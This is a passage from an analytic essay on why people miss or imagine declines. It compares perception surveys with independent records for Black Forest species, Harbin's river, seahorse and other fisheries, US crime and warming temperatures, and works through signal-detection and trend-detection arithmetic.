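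In laboratory studies, people's lean can change a great deal while their sensitivity barely changes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets such as weapons in baggage scans or abnormalities in medical images. When targets were rare, people leaned strongly towards answering that there was none. Their lean shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity changed by only about 0.13, which could easily have been chance. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in lean, so publication bias may have inflated the 1.8 figure.

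Feedback on every answer strengthened the lean towards "no target", as Lyu and colleagues' results suggest it would. People who judge slow changes in society hardly ever learn whether they were right, so they have no similar feedback to correct a lean in either direction. Knowledge may also affect how people respond to rarity. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts detected fractures better than novices did, however common the fractures were. Experts leaned more towards answering "fracture" when fractures were common, while novices leaned more towards it when fractures were rare. The statistical evidence for this difference was modest.

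But sensitivity and lean describe a pattern of answers without explaining it. If fading memories make the past seem better to a person by the same amount in every case, she will report more real declines and more imaginary ones. Someone who remembers accurately but likes to complain could produce exactly the same percentages, so we can't use lean to distinguish a memory illusion from a habit of speech.

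A person's lean towards reporting decline also varies with the subject and the period. The 387 Americans saw moral decline during their own lives but none before, and in other surveys many people reported that the treatment of minorities had improved. Someone with a fixed lean should have reported decline in all these cases, especially for the years she could not remember. A single figure for a person's lean would not show these differences.

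The method also needs correct answers to compare people's judgements against. Levari and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity for their experiments because a question such as whether a face is threatening has no correct answer. Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem for colours by deciding that blue began at the middle of the range. To judge whether people are right about a trend, researchers need an independent record, a starting date and a rule for how large a fall counts as a decline.

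Of these four accounts, only lean implies that reducing one error increases the other, and only if sensitivity stays the same. If Bill became as reluctant to report decline as Carol, his false alarms would fall from 69% to 16%, but his misses would rise from 16% to 69%. Warning people about declinism might likewise only replace false alarms with misses, and warning them about shifting baselines might do the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, people need better information about the past.

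## Studies that count both errors in the same people

To count misses and false alarms in the same people, researchers have to ask them about things that have declined and things that have not, and check the answers against an independent record. Few have done so. Papworth and colleagues, for example, had bird counts for their Yorkshire village, but they asked residents which birds were most common, not which had declined. A survey from the Black Forest in south-west Germany comes closest.

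### Eighteen species in the Black Forest

In *Species changes are being misperceived*, Munteanu, Sousa-Silva and colleagues (2024) questioned 311 people who lived or worked in the region, or once had. Respondents judged how eight kinds of tree and ten kinds of bird had changed there since they were 18. The researchers kept only the 4,095 judgements about species that the respondent could recognise and name. They compared these with forestry statistics and population estimates from the official lists of threatened birds. *Monitoring Data and Public Perception Diverge* (2026), published in *Environment and Behavior*, appears to be the journal version.

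The study was right to give each person a separate starting year, because the correct answer can depend on it. The state had about 10,000 green woodpecker territories in the 1960s, 7,100 in the late 1980s and 12,000 by 2020. Someone who turned 18 in 1988 had lived through a large increase, but the change since the 1960s was small enough for the researchers to call the species stable.

Respondents were right about a third of the time.

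| Judgement | Share of all judgements |
|---|---|
| Right that the species was stable | 10% |
| Right about how the species had changed | 24% |
| Saw no change in a species that had changed ("change blindness") | 29% |
| Saw a change, but got its direction or size wrong ("shifted baseline") | 22% |
| Saw a change in a stable species ("memory illusion") | Roughly 14% |

The name "shifted baseline" is misleading here because the category mixes opposite mistakes. It includes people who thought a declining bird had become more common, people who called a large decline moderate, and people who called a moderate decline large. The first two groups underestimate the decline, as shifting baseline syndrome predicts, but the third exaggerates it. For trees, the questionnaire offered only "decline", "stable" and "increase", so every tree judgement in this category was wrong about the direction of change.

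"Change blindness" is also a broad category. It covers anyone who answered "no change" when there had been one, including people with personal amnesia and people who missed an increase. Increases made up 2,023 of the judgements and declines only 1,103, so the most common error in the survey was not necessarily a failure to notice loss.

Age made almost no difference. People over 60 were very slightly more likely to miss a change, and people between 30 and 50 were very slightly more accurate. The Black Forest survey could not detect generational amnesia because respondents judged only changes during their own adult lives. People who felt more connected to nature did a little better, but even they were more likely to be wrong than right.

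Munteanu and colleagues recruited academics, foresters and conservation workers as well as the general public, so their respondents were not a random sample. The researchers expect the public as a whole would do worse.

### Detection or a lean towards "decline"?

Respondents were more accurate about declines than about increases. They may have noticed losses more readily, or they may just have been inclined to answer "decline", the tendency described earlier. Either could produce this result. For example, people who knew nothing about any species but answered "decline" 40% of the time, "no change" 40% of the time and "increase" 20% of the time would correctly identify about 40% of declines but only about 20% of increases.

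| What happened to the species | Number of judgements | Right by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 1,103 | 40% |
| Stayed stable | 959 | 40% |
| Increased | 2,023 | 20% |

The guessers are twice as accurate about declines as about increases, although they can't tell one from the other. They are right 30% of the time overall, not far below the 34% in the survey. But the survey respondents had a harder task, because for birds they also had to choose the right size of change.

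To separate people's ability to detect real declines from a general tendency to answer "decline", we would need to know how often they gave that answer for species that were stable or increasing. Munteanu and colleagues show those answers in a chart but not in a table. They write that respondents tended to perceive declines "where there are none", so that tendency probably explains at least part of the advantage.

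The published figures do allow a simpler test, which is whether respondents could tell changed species from stable ones. They were right in about 410 of the 959 judgements about stable species and reported a change in the other 57%. For species that had changed, they reported a change in 61% of cases. This gives a sensitivity score of only about 0.1, where 0 means no ability to tell the two groups apart.

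That figure depends on which of two conflicting numbers in the preprint is correct. The preprint gives the "shifted baseline" judgements as 22% of the total but also as 1,110, which would be 27%. The 22% fits the other percentages. If 1,110 is correct, the 10% and 24% in the first table must be wrong, and sensitivity rises to about 0.6, which would still be poor and close to the 0.5 of Bill and Carol in the earlier example.

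A low average can hide good knowledge of a few species. Respondents' answers were among their most accurate for the capercaillie, a large forest grouse whose numbers fell by 73%, and they also did well on the Douglas fir, which had increased more than fivefold. Yet they were especially likely to overlook the decline of the fieldfare, a thrush whose numbers fell by 93%, and of the Scots pine, which lost half its area. A uniform tendency to answer "decline" would have helped them equally with all three declining species, so they did know something about particular species.

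News coverage may explain some of this. Munteanu and colleagues searched German-language media for articles since 2000 that mentioned each species and the region, and found 107 for the capercaillie and one for the fieldfare. But coverage does not explain everything, since respondents were also accurate about the jay, which had only five articles. The researchers describe the jay's coverage as moderate to high, but they say the black woodpecker, which also had five articles, had almost none.

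The difference between species also weakens the general finding about declines. Only five of the eighteen species had declined since the 1960s, and the spruce's 7% loss barely qualifies as a decline. In the researchers' statistical models, the species being judged mattered far more than whether it had increased or declined. With so few declining species, a famous one like the capercaillie could account for much of the apparent advantage.

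Some of the recorded errors may not be errors. Munteanu and colleagues had no data after about 2015, so they assumed that earlier trends had continued. They therefore scored respondents in their early twenties entirely against projected numbers. For the nuthatch, the projection reaches about 300,000 territories by 2020, although the official list published in 2019 gives 150,000 to 250,000. The bird estimates also cover all of Baden-Württemberg, not just the Black Forest.

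The threshold for change also affects how many errors are counted. The researchers counted a bird population as changed if it rose or fell by more than 20%, but a tree species if its area changed by more than 5%, because forests change slowly. A forester who called a 6% loss of spruce "stable" would therefore count as having missed a change. People missed changes in 35% of their judgements about trees and 25% of those about birds, and the lower threshold for trees may partly explain the difference.

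### A river that got worse and then better

Residents of Harbin, in north-east China, gave much more accurate answers than people in the Black Forest, and their mistakes tended to be optimistic. Gao and colleagues surveyed 1,018 people about Qunli New Town, a district that replaced farmland, fishponds and marsh. They asked about changes in the area of green space, the water quality of the Songhua River and the number of fish species in the river. According to official records, all three had fallen and then begun to recover in 2009. The river had 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020.

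Respondents could choose among several patterns of change, and the correct one depended on when they first knew the place. Those who came before 2009 should have reported a decline followed by a recovery, and those who came later should have reported an improvement. Most people answered correctly for all three features, even for fish, which few would have seen.

People who were wrong tended to say that things had simply improved, which is the opposite of what declinism predicts. Gao and colleagues interpret this error as personal amnesia, in which people who had been there during the decline forgot it and remembered only the recovery that followed.

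Some of them were still right that the river had more species than at the start. It had 56 species of fish in 1990, so someone who arrived that year and answered "improved" in a survey after 2020 was wrong about the pattern but right about the overall change. The answer would have been counted as correct in a survey that compared only those two dates.

The high accuracy is also partly ambiguous, because someone who always answers "improved" would be right about everything after 2009 without knowing anything about the river. Newcomers could do well by leaning towards good news, just as people in the Black Forest could do well on declining species by leaning towards bad news. Only residents who knew the area before 2009 had to remember that conditions had changed direction.

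Length of experience mattered more than age. Gao and colleagues scored each person on 14 factual questions, five about the area before its redevelopment and nine about it afterwards. People who had known the place for ten years longer got about 27% more of the questions about the past right, and 16% more of those about the present. Once the researchers took experience into account, age had no significant effect. A 60-year-old newcomer, like a young person, has not seen the old conditions. Surveys that use age as a stand-in for experience can hide this difference where many people have moved.

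People who had often visited the old town, or lived there, knew less about present conditions. An 88-year-old retired engineer who used to work at a pumping plant there told the researchers that he no longer had any reason to go. Someone like him could remember the past perfectly and still misjudge a trend because he was wrong about the present.

People who got local environmental information from television answered about 8% fewer of the questions about the past correctly. One interviewee, a 28-year-old bank clerk, had gathered from television that the river had steadily improved and had never been seriously polluted this century, which Gao and colleagues say is untrue. State-run television may have taught people a false history, but other differences between viewers and non-viewers could also explain the association, which was only just statistically significant.

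Nearly half of the residents (48%) chose the wrong year for the start of restoration at one of the wetlands. People who remember a change correctly but misdate it can misjudge the trend, as Ruth in Eastmere did when she dated the loss of lapwings too late.

The official records are another weak point. Gao and colleagues call them limited but the best they could obtain. Local authorities had promoted both the development and the restoration, so they had a reason to present the recovery favourably. If the records overstate the recovery, the researchers counted some overly optimistic answers as correct.

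### Can a baseline drift upwards?

After a recovery like Harbin's, young people may see improved conditions as normal, so a baseline can rise as well as fall. Haluza and Wagner (2025), in *The Drifting Baseline Syndrome*, propose a name for shifts in both directions. They surveyed 899 German speakers, who reported declines in fish and birds but thought microbial diversity had increased. Younger people were generally less likely to recognise change, although this did not hold in every age group.

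The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Haluza and Wagner's summary of the survey mentions no independent record, so the answers can't be checked for accuracy. They also questioned people only once, so they could not observe anyone's baseline moving. The answers about microbes must be mostly guesswork, since people can't see microbes, but those answers do show that people guessing about something unfamiliar do not always guess that it has declined.

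*Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, the study of British nature reserves, offers a little support for upward drift. It found signs of "lifting baselines" in how managers ranked conservation priorities, but for only one of the six bird species.

### How memories of seahorses affect extinction risk

Conservationists sometimes have to rely on memory because nobody kept records. In *How does the accuracy of fisher knowledge affect seahorse conservation status?*, O'Donnell, Pajaro and Vincent (2010) tried to reconstruct the history of a seahorse fishery in the central Philippines by combining fishers' memories of earlier catches with logbooks. They found that fishers may exaggerate their early catches, and that the catches they remember vary less than those in the logbooks.

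The estimated decline depends heavily on how much researchers trust fishers' memories. For example, fishers might recall catching 20 seahorses a night decades ago, while logbooks show 5 a night now.

| Assumption about memory | Real catch in the past | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Fishers remember correctly | 20 | 75% |
| They remember twice the real catch | 10 | 50% |
| They remember four times the real catch | 5 | None |

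These numbers are invented, but the real ones caused the same difficulty. In *Shifting baselines and memory illusions* (2010), a commentary on the seahorse study, Daw notes that different assumptions led to "wildly differing assessments of extinction risk". In response, O'Donnell and colleagues ask researchers to state their assumptions about memory and test how much each one changes the result. Their follow-up, *Improving conservation and fishery assessments with local knowledge* (2010), notes that there are no formal guidelines for interpreting local knowledge.

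Fishers can also misjudge the number of fish even when they remember their catches perfectly. Daw lists ways an estimate based on catches could go wrong when a population is shrinking and fishing is increasing.

| Source of error | Decline seems |
|---|---|
| Fishers become more skilled or get better equipment | Too small |
| Fishers' health or equipment gets worse | Too large |
| Fishers travel to new areas | Too small |
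| Fishers crowd and get in one another's way | Too large |
| The animals that are easiest to catch disappear first | Too large |
| Fishers switch between species | Too small or too large |
| Scientists have data for only a short period | Too small |
| Memory illusion | Too large |
| Personal amnesia | Too small |
| Generational amnesia | Too small |
| Catches vary greatly from trip to trip | Too small |

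More of the listed errors hide a decline than exaggerate it, but this count doesn't measure their size, and one strong memory illusion could outweigh all the others. The first six errors do not involve memory. For example, an ageing fisher who catches less each year may sincerely report that there are fewer seahorses, even though the main change is in his own strength. If the population were stable, his report would be a false alarm that better memory would not prevent.

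Daw also suggests that if a fisher usually catches two or three seahorses but once caught a hundred, the exceptional night may dominate his memory. Scientists transform their data so that a few extreme values don't control the result, but it is unclear whether the brain does anything similar. Large swings from night to night also make a slow decline hard to notice.

O'Donnell, Molloy and Vincent (2012), in *Comparing fisher interviews, logbooks, and catch landings estimates of extraction rates*, compared what fishers in a small-scale fishery recalled with records for the same fishers. Interviews, logbooks and records of the catch brought ashore all showed no trend in catch rates, so the fishers as a group did not imagine a decline. However, they greatly overstated their "typical" catches, though not their "bad" ones, and what a fisher recalled for a given year was unrelated to what he had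 landed.

Forgotten trips could explain why typical catches seem larger in memory, since O'Donnell, Molloy and Vincent found that logbooks recorded trips with no catch that other methods largely missed. If a fisher catches nothing on four nights out of ten, three seahorses on each of five nights, and 30 on the remaining night, he averages 4.5 a night. If he forgets the four empty nights, the average rises to 7.5.

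This kind of error doesn't always distort a trend. If the fisher forgets empty nights in every period, he overstates both past and present catches, and the errors roughly cancel out. But if researchers compare his remembered 7.5 with a current logbook average of 4.5, they will find a 40% decline even though nothing has changed. The false decline then comes from the researchers' choice of data, because the fisher has not said that anything declined.

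### Which error is more common?

These studies don't all test the same thing, and only some of them could have found both errors.

| Study | Independent record | Real declines to miss | Chances for a false alarm | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Forest | Forestry statistics and bird estimates | Yes | Yes | Missed changes, but also imagined ones |
| Harbin | Official records | Yes, before 2009 | Yes, after 2009 | Saw only improvement |
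| German speakers | None mentioned | Unknown | Unknown | Impossible to score |
| Seahorse fishery | Logbooks, but not for the remembered years | Size uncertain | Uncertain | Past catches perhaps too high |
| Small-scale fishery (2012) | Logbooks and landings | No | Yes | Typical catches too high, but no imagined trend |

Neither error is clearly more common overall. People in the Black Forest seem to have leaned towards seeing decline and people in Harbin towards seeing improvement, while the fishers in the 2012 comparison correctly reported no trend. These differences count against the idea that people everywhere see decline regardless of the facts. People in the Black Forest also recognised the loss of the capercaillie, so shifting baselines do not seem to always hide decline.

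The reasons for the difference between the German and Chinese results are harder to establish. The Black Forest survey asked about up to 18 species, some of which changed slowly and received almost no publicity. Harbin residents judged only three features, and their city had built a new town with large parks. The questions, samples and records also differed, so the contrast may have little to do with national culture or general optimism.

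A group can make both errors without showing that any one person does. In the Black Forest, some respondents might have reported decline for nearly every species while others reported no change in any. The group would then have many misses and many false alarms, even if nobody made both mistakes often. Munteanu and colleagues collected about 13 judgements per person, enough for a rough estimate of each person's misses and false alarms, and they offer their data on request.

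## Which losses are missed and which are imagined

American crime and Mexican fish stocks differ in too many ways for comparing them to explain much. Crime involves the behavior of strangers, most people learn about it from the news, and pollsters ask how it has changed in the past year. Fishers handle fish themselves, can count them, and often describe changes over a whole career. If people imagine a rise in crime but underestimate a fall in fish, any of these differences could be the reason. It is more useful to compare cases that differ in few ways, such as two questions about crime that the same people answered, or two charts of the same warming.

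### News about strangers

Gallup regularly asks Americans whether there is more crime than a year ago, both in the country and where they live. Between 1989 and 2022, an average of 67% said there was more in the country, but only 44% said there was more in their own area.

These averages don't show that anyone was wrong. When crime rises nationally, everyone should report a national rise, but only people in places where it rose should report a local one. A year of falling crime is a better test, because anyone who reports a national rise is then wrong.

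In 2025, murder fell sharply in the United States, along with every other type of violent and property crime, according to crime analyst Asher's *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (2026). Crime that victims did not report to the police also fell, so the drop was not just a change in police records. Crime kept falling into 2026, according to Asher's *Crime Has Continued to Drop in the US in 2026*. Yet in November 2026, 46% of Americans, the lowest share since 2001, said there was more crime in the country than a year before.

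People were less likely to imagine a rise in crime in places they knew. Gallup reports that in 2025 just under half of people thought crime was rising nationally, but only 30% thought it was rising in their own area. Some of the 30% may have been right, since crime can rise in one town while it falls across the country.

But few people can observe a local trend in crime directly. Suppose a neighbourhood has about ten burglaries a year and the underlying rate drops by a tenth. Chance moves the yearly count up or down by about three, so even a resident who heard of every burglary could not detect the drop. The share of people who thought local crime was rising also fell by 19 points in a single year, which is hard to explain by what residents had witnessed themselves. People may think better of their own area simply because they spend so many uneventful days there, or because they are fond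 of it.

Politics affects answers about national crime even more. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans who said that crime had risen fell from 90% to 35%, while the share of Democrats who said so rose from 29% to 45%. A change in crime can't have moved the two parties in opposite directions.

*What Midterm Voters Said About Crime* (Asher, 2026) reports on a survey of 113,000 voters in the 2026 midterm elections. Very few called crime a major problem in their own community, but most called it one in big cities. Both ratings could be accurate, because voters were rating the level of crime, not its change over time, and big cities may have more of it. But rural people, who have the least experience of big-city crime, were among the most likely to call it a major problem.

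People sometimes recognise a decline better when the news covers it. In the Black Forest, they recognised the heavily reported fall in capercaillie numbers better than the little-reported fall in fieldfare numbers. Crime news may be more misleading because a report on a murder is about one murder, whereas a report on the capercaillie is usually about its decline. Editors can still fill a bulletin with murders after the number has halved, so audiences learn little about the trend from coverage of single events.

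### Seeing for oneself

Direct contact with a thing seems to help people notice real losses, although the evidence is mixed. Wester (2023), in *Public perception of an important urban estuary*, surveyed 1,146 residents of Miami-Dade County about Biscayne Bay, where scientists have documented pollution, dying seagrass and mass deaths of fish. Nearly nine in ten respondents used the bay at least once a year. The median answer was that its health had "somewhat declined" over the past ten years. Residents typically had the direction right, though a general tendency to assume decline would produce the same answer. "Somewhat" has no unit, so the answer also can't show whether they underestimated the decline.

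Trap fishers in the Seychelles reported more decline than the official catch records showed. *Perceptions of trends in Seychelles artisanal trap fisheries* (Daw, Robinson and Graham, 2011) compared the fishers' accounts of the previous ten years with surveys of landed catches and counts of fish by scientific divers. Only 18 of the fishers had enough continuous experience with the right kind of trap to judge a trend. The divers' counts gave different results at different sites, so the catch surveys and the divers' counts didn't agree with each other either.

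The fishers may have exaggerated, or they may have known something that the landings data did not show, such as how much harder they were working for the same catch. Daw and colleagues consider both explanations, but the data are not enough to tell which is right.

Newfoundland fishers became alarmed because the northern cod they landed were getting smaller, while scientific monitoring failed to detect that fishing was destroying the stock, according to van Densen and McCay (2007) in *Improving communication from managers to fishers in Europe and the US*. In the early 1990s, landings of Atlantic cod in Canada fell by more than 90%.

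Van Densen and McCay also describe a scientific record that showed changes that had not happened. After 1993, catch rates of North Sea plaice hardly changed, but scientists' successive estimates of the stock varied by a factor of two. The scientists' later revised estimates closely matched the catch rates. A researcher who had scored plaice fishers against the earlier estimates would have marked correct answers as misses.

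Still, fishers directly observe only their catch, not the whole stock. Daw (2008), in *How Fishers Count*, compared the catch rates that fishers reported in five countries around the western Indian Ocean with the weight of fish that divers found on the reefs. The weight of fish varied sixfold but had no detectable relationship with the reported catch rates. The study compared places rather than years, but it suggests that catches can be a poor guide to the number of fish.

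### How fast unusual weather becomes normal

People can get used to a change within a few years, long before a new generation replaces them. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured this with 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared the number of posts mentioning the weather in each county each week with how far that week's temperature was from the county's 1981–1990 average for the same week.

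People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, especially when cold weeks were colder than normal or hot weeks were hotter. But the effect faded with repetition. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C below the old average drew no extra comment in places that had had similar cold for more than five years in a row. Comment on unusual heat in humid places seemed to fade even faster, but the heat estimates were less precise.

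Moore and colleagues inferred from the pattern in cold weather that people's baseline was the weather of two to eight years earlier, with most weight on years two to four. A baseline that recent hides nearly all of a steady change. Suppose summers warm by 0.05 °C a year and people compare each one with the average of the summers two to eight years before. That average matches the summer five years ago, so every summer feels 0.25 °C warmer than normal, even after 80 years, when total warming has reached 4 °C.

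Moore and colleagues did a similar calculation with 40 climate simulations that assumed very high emissions throughout the twenty-first century. Temperatures were only slightly above the shifting baseline, and in 26% of years they were below it, so people would have found those years cool for the time.

To check whether people had stopped minding the weather or only stopped mentioning it, the researchers also scored the mood of posts that contained no weather words. Posts were gloomier in uncomfortable temperatures, and this effect had not weakened after five to ten years of exposure. So people apparently still felt worse in weather they had stopped mentioning. Writers on climate call this the "boiling frog" effect, after the untrue story of a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it dies.

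The posts cover less than three years, so Moore and colleagues didn't observe the same people getting used to changed temperatures. They inferred the five-year period by comparing places and seasons with different temperature histories. They also measured what people chose to mention, not whether people thought temperatures had changed. Someone who has stopped tweeting about mild winters might still say, if a researcher asked, that winters were colder in her childhood. The result concerns average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues expect that people may get used to storms, floods and wildfires less easily.

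Memory matters more over longer periods. Within their lifetimes, people may forget how things were and miss a real decline, or remember the past as better than it was and see a decline that didn't happen. They are more likely to miss losses that ended before they were born.

People can imagine a decline even over a short period, as the answers about crime show. Most things change little in a year, so people asked about the past year have little real change to detect, and their leanings influence their answers more.

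### Sudden steps and slow slopes

People notice a change more easily when it appears as a series of events that either happened or did not. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Dubey and colleagues gave each participant one of two charts about a fictional town. One chart showed the average winter temperature each year, and the other showed whether the lake had frozen. The researchers generated both data sets to have equally strong trends.

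People who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw the temperature chart did. Across experiments with 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (margin of error 0.26 to 0.54), so the average person in the lake group perceived more impact than about 66% of the temperature group. The lake group also believed the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen temperatures. *Informing the Boiling Frog* reports that the result held with real lake and temperature records.

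In follow-up experiments with 398 people, the researchers asked whether the data contained a sudden shift and when it occurred. People with the yes-or-no chart were more likely to see a shift and agreed more about its date. The trend was in fact gradual, so the chart made people less likely to underestimate the change by leading them to see a sudden shift that wasn't there.

The same illusion could create false alarms where there is no trend. Suppose a lake freezes in half of all winters, at random. Over 50 winters, there is a 55% chance that it will stay free of ice for at least five winters in a row. Someone who lived through such a run might well conclude that the climate had changed.

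The idea for the experiments came partly from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, which had not frozen over for several years. One of the researchers, then a student, talked to long-term residents and searched old newspapers. She found that skating on the lake had declined steeply over the past century and that residents missed it. Had they not missed skating, they might have overlooked the slow warming behind its decline.

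The skating case complicates the idea that people overlook a loss when it also removes their chances to notice it. Without ice, nobody goes to the lake to skate, but residents expected to skate every winter and noticed when they couldn't. People don't expect to hear a cuckoo on a fixed date, so someone who hears none this spring may not think about it. The retired engineer in Harbin was in a similar position because he no longer visited the place he was asked about.

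Daw recommends asking people when they last caught or saw a species, so that they recall an event rather than try to notice this kind of absence. A woman who has never noticed the cuckoo's decline may realise when asked that she has not heard one for nine years. Her answer also gives the researcher a date to check.

### Variation that hides a trend

Large variation from year to year can hide a slow loss even from someone who watches closely and remembers perfectly. The fisheries scientist Wim van Densen showed in 2001 that variation limits people's ability to see trends, as Daw notes in the commentary on seahorses.

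A calculation shows how strong the limit is. Suppose a stock shrinks by 2% a year, and an observer knows its exact size every year and fits a straight line through the figures. She uses a logarithmic scale, on which equal percentage changes are equal distances. By a common rule, she accepts the trend once its slope is at least twice its standard error, which measures how much chance variation typically tilts the line. If *s* is the variation from year to year, *b* the yearly decline and *n* the number of years, then:

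standard error = *s* ÷ √[*n*(*n*² − 1) ÷ 12]

The decline equals two standard errors when:

*n*(*n*² − 1) = 48 × (*s* ÷ *b*)²

With a decline of 2% a year, this gives the following waiting times.

| Variation from year to year | Years of observation needed | Stock lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 18% |
| 20% | 17 | 28% |
| 50% | 31 | 45% |
| 100% | 49 | 62% |

With 50% variation, almost half of the stock is gone before a perfect observer can be reasonably confident that it is declining. Real people will usually take longer, since they forget and don't fit lines to their memories. The table also understates the time needed, because at exactly two standard errors, about half of observers would by chance see a weaker trend than the rule requires. To have an 80% chance of meeting the rule with 50% variation, an observer needs about 39 years.

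Variation can also make people see changes that did not happen. If a stock with 50% variation is shrinking by 2% a year, a line through five years of the observer's figures will still slope upwards about 45% of the time. With 10% variation, it will slope upwards about 26% of the time. A stock with no long-term trend will seem to decline in half of all five-year periods. In signal detection terms, variation lowers sensitivity, so it increases both misses and false alarms.

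Fishers also face variation of this size from day to day, separate from the variation between years shown in the table above. The daily catches of individual gillnet fishers vary by about 50% to 80% of the average, those of trawlers by 10% to 50%, and those of sport anglers by more than 100%. These figures are from van Densen, cited in an analysis of Lake Chilwa in Malawi by FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. If a fisher's catches vary by 65% from day to day, and each day is independent, the average over 200 days varies by only about 5%. Differences between good and bad years add to that.

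But the fisher has to combine all 200 days to benefit from this averaging, and memory is badly suited to that. Van Densen and McCay write that many fishers rely on a short and selective memory and have few means of turning their logbooks into useful information. A logbook would therefore help a fisher notice a slow loss even if the fisher remembered particular days very well.

On Lake Malombe, also in Malawi, people using different nets had good reason to disagree about how catches were changing. Gillnet catches of chambo, a valuable local fish, fell from 25 kg to 1 kg per 100 metres of net after 1984. But total gillnet catches showed no clear trend in seven of the 16 five-year periods that FAO examined. In the five years before 1992, catches fell in one type of seine net, rose in another, and showed no trend in gillnets. Catches in the large seines designed for chambo showed no trend in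 any five-year period. FAO concludes that the crews using these seines must have changed how they fished, perhaps by using bigger nets, making more hauls or moving to new areas.

An official record can be free of memory errors and still vary too much to reveal a trend quickly. FAO found that the monthly records for Lake Chilwa varied far more than real fishers' catches could, and attributed much of this to how officials combined the daily figures.

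### Countable things and moral ones

Countable things seem easier to judge than diffuse ones, but a count helps only if the unit stays the same. Seychelles trap fishers sell their fish in tied packets at a fairly constant price, and the average packet grew from 2.94 kg in 1996 to 3.63 kg in 2004–05. A fisher who sold ten packets a day in 1996 and eight in 2004–05 would count a 20% decline, even though both catches weighed about 29 kg. Daw and colleagues corrected for this by converting packets to kilograms, but a fisher comparing past and present in his head might not.

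People sometimes judge conditions correctly even when there is nothing obvious to count. Most residents of Harbin were right about the quality of their river's water, and those who were wrong tended to see improvement.

The best-known cases of imagined decline concern morality, but many Americans see improvement in the treatment of minorities, where they know that laws have changed. A new law is a sudden change, like a lake that stops freezing, so it is easier to notice than a gradual change in how often strangers help one another.

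People can be wrong about material things too. In the Black Forest, people judging stable species said more than half the time that the species had changed. It is harder to test whether people miss a real moral decline, because there are few independent records of moral conduct. So there is much less evidence for a contrast between moral and material subjects than for one between distant and nearby crime.

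### Perceptions of climate and the weather records

Researchers have compared perceptions with records much more often for climate than for any other subject, but most of these comparisons are of limited use. *A systematic review of studies comparing environmental change perceptions* (Rusere, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) covered 204 articles published between 2010 and 2025. Most concerned rainfall and temperature, and most of the research took place in Africa and Asia. Many reported that people's perceptions matched instrument records.

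In more than 100 of the articles, the researchers did not say which period they had asked people to recall. Those answers are hard to score, just as answers about Eastmere's lapwings are when the question gives no starting year. When researchers did give a period, it often did not match the period of the weather data. Only a few statistically tested how well people's perceptions agreed with the records. Most compared the two informally, so a researcher who expected agreement could easily find it.

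Agreement about temperature is also an easy test, because the climate has warmed in most places and "hotter" is nearly always the right answer. Rainfall is a better test because it has increased in some places and decreased in others, but it is also harder to judge. In an invented but plausible case, temperatures rise by 0.03 °C a year and vary by 0.3 °C between years, while rainfall drops by 1% a year and varies by 30%. By the formula above, a perfect observer needs about 17 years to see the warming and 35 to see the drop in rainfall. Researchers should therefore report results for temperature and rainfall separately.

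The agreement in these articles need not conflict with the American tweets, because people who have stopped commenting on warmth may still remember particular winters or have heard about climate change. People may therefore go decades without mentioning a gradual loss, yet report it when first surveyed about it.

### When a better pasture is in view

Where people live can affect how they judge environmental decline more than their age does. Dai, Kienast and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of spatial heterogeneity and temporal shifts in ecological baselines*, used photographs to ask herders on the Qinghai-Tibetan Plateau how degraded grasslands were and how urgently they needed restoring. The herders' answers differed between generations as shifting baseline syndrome predicts, but they differed more between places.

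Herders were more concerned in landscapes with varied terrain, where grassland in different states of degradation lay close together. A healthy slope beside a bare one gives people a baseline they can see, so they can suspect that something is wrong with the bare slope without remembering how it used to look or hearing about it from their parents. This may also explain why some people can recognise a loss that began before they were born.

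Dai and colleagues found that where grass growth was unstable, herders tolerated more degradation and had unrealistically high hopes for restoration. This fits the calculation about variation. If the grass often fails and recovers, a herder can reasonably mistake a lasting decline for another bad spell. But the researchers did not test whether herders judged a trend correctly, and regions with steady and unstable grass may differ in other ways, such as how much people depend on their herds.

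### Domain by domain

A simple rule, with exceptions, is that people imagine decline in things they know about from news of strangers and miss gradual decline in nature. The table compares this rule with the cases that have some kind of record or repeated survey. Evidence counts as strong only where a good record covers the same period as people's answers. In many of the exceptions, something specific drew people's attention, such as smaller fish in the net, a famous bird or a winter without skating.

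| Domain | Likely error | Strength of evidence | Fits the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in the United States, year to year | False alarms | Strong, with police figures and surveys of victims | Yes |
| Crime in people's own area | Fewer false alarms | Weak, because national polls don't match answers to local records | Yes |
| Everyday kindness and honesty | False alarms | Moderate, because surveys and laboratory games stand in for a record of conduct | Yes |
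| Treatment of minorities | No clear error, as many people see improvement | Weak, because nobody scored the answers | No |
| Fish stocks across generations | Younger people underestimate the loss | Moderate, with consistent differences by age but few good records | Yes |
| Seychelles trap fishing over ten years | Possibly exaggerated decline | Weak, with 18 fishers and records that disagree | No |
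| Northern cod before the collapse | None, as fishers saw a warning sign that scientists missed | Weak, as a single case | No |
| Warming, in everyday talk | Misses after about five years | Moderate, because the data show what people mention and not what they believe | Yes |
| Warming, when researchers ask | Often no error | Weak, because many studies give no recall period | No |
| Rainfall | Either | Weak, for the same reason | Unclear |
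| Little-publicised species, such as the fieldfare | Misses | Moderate, with official estimates but few declining species | Yes |
| Well-known species, such as the capercaillie | Few misses | Moderate, with the same limits | No |
| Harbin's river | Misses of the earlier decline | Moderate, with official records that may flatter the recovery | Yes |
| Biscayne Bay over ten years | Few misses of the direction, size unknown | Weak, because the survey had no comparison without a decline | No |
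| Skating on Lake Carnegie | None, as residents felt the loss | Weak, with one town's interviews and newspapers | No |

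## What people notice of AI's effects on them

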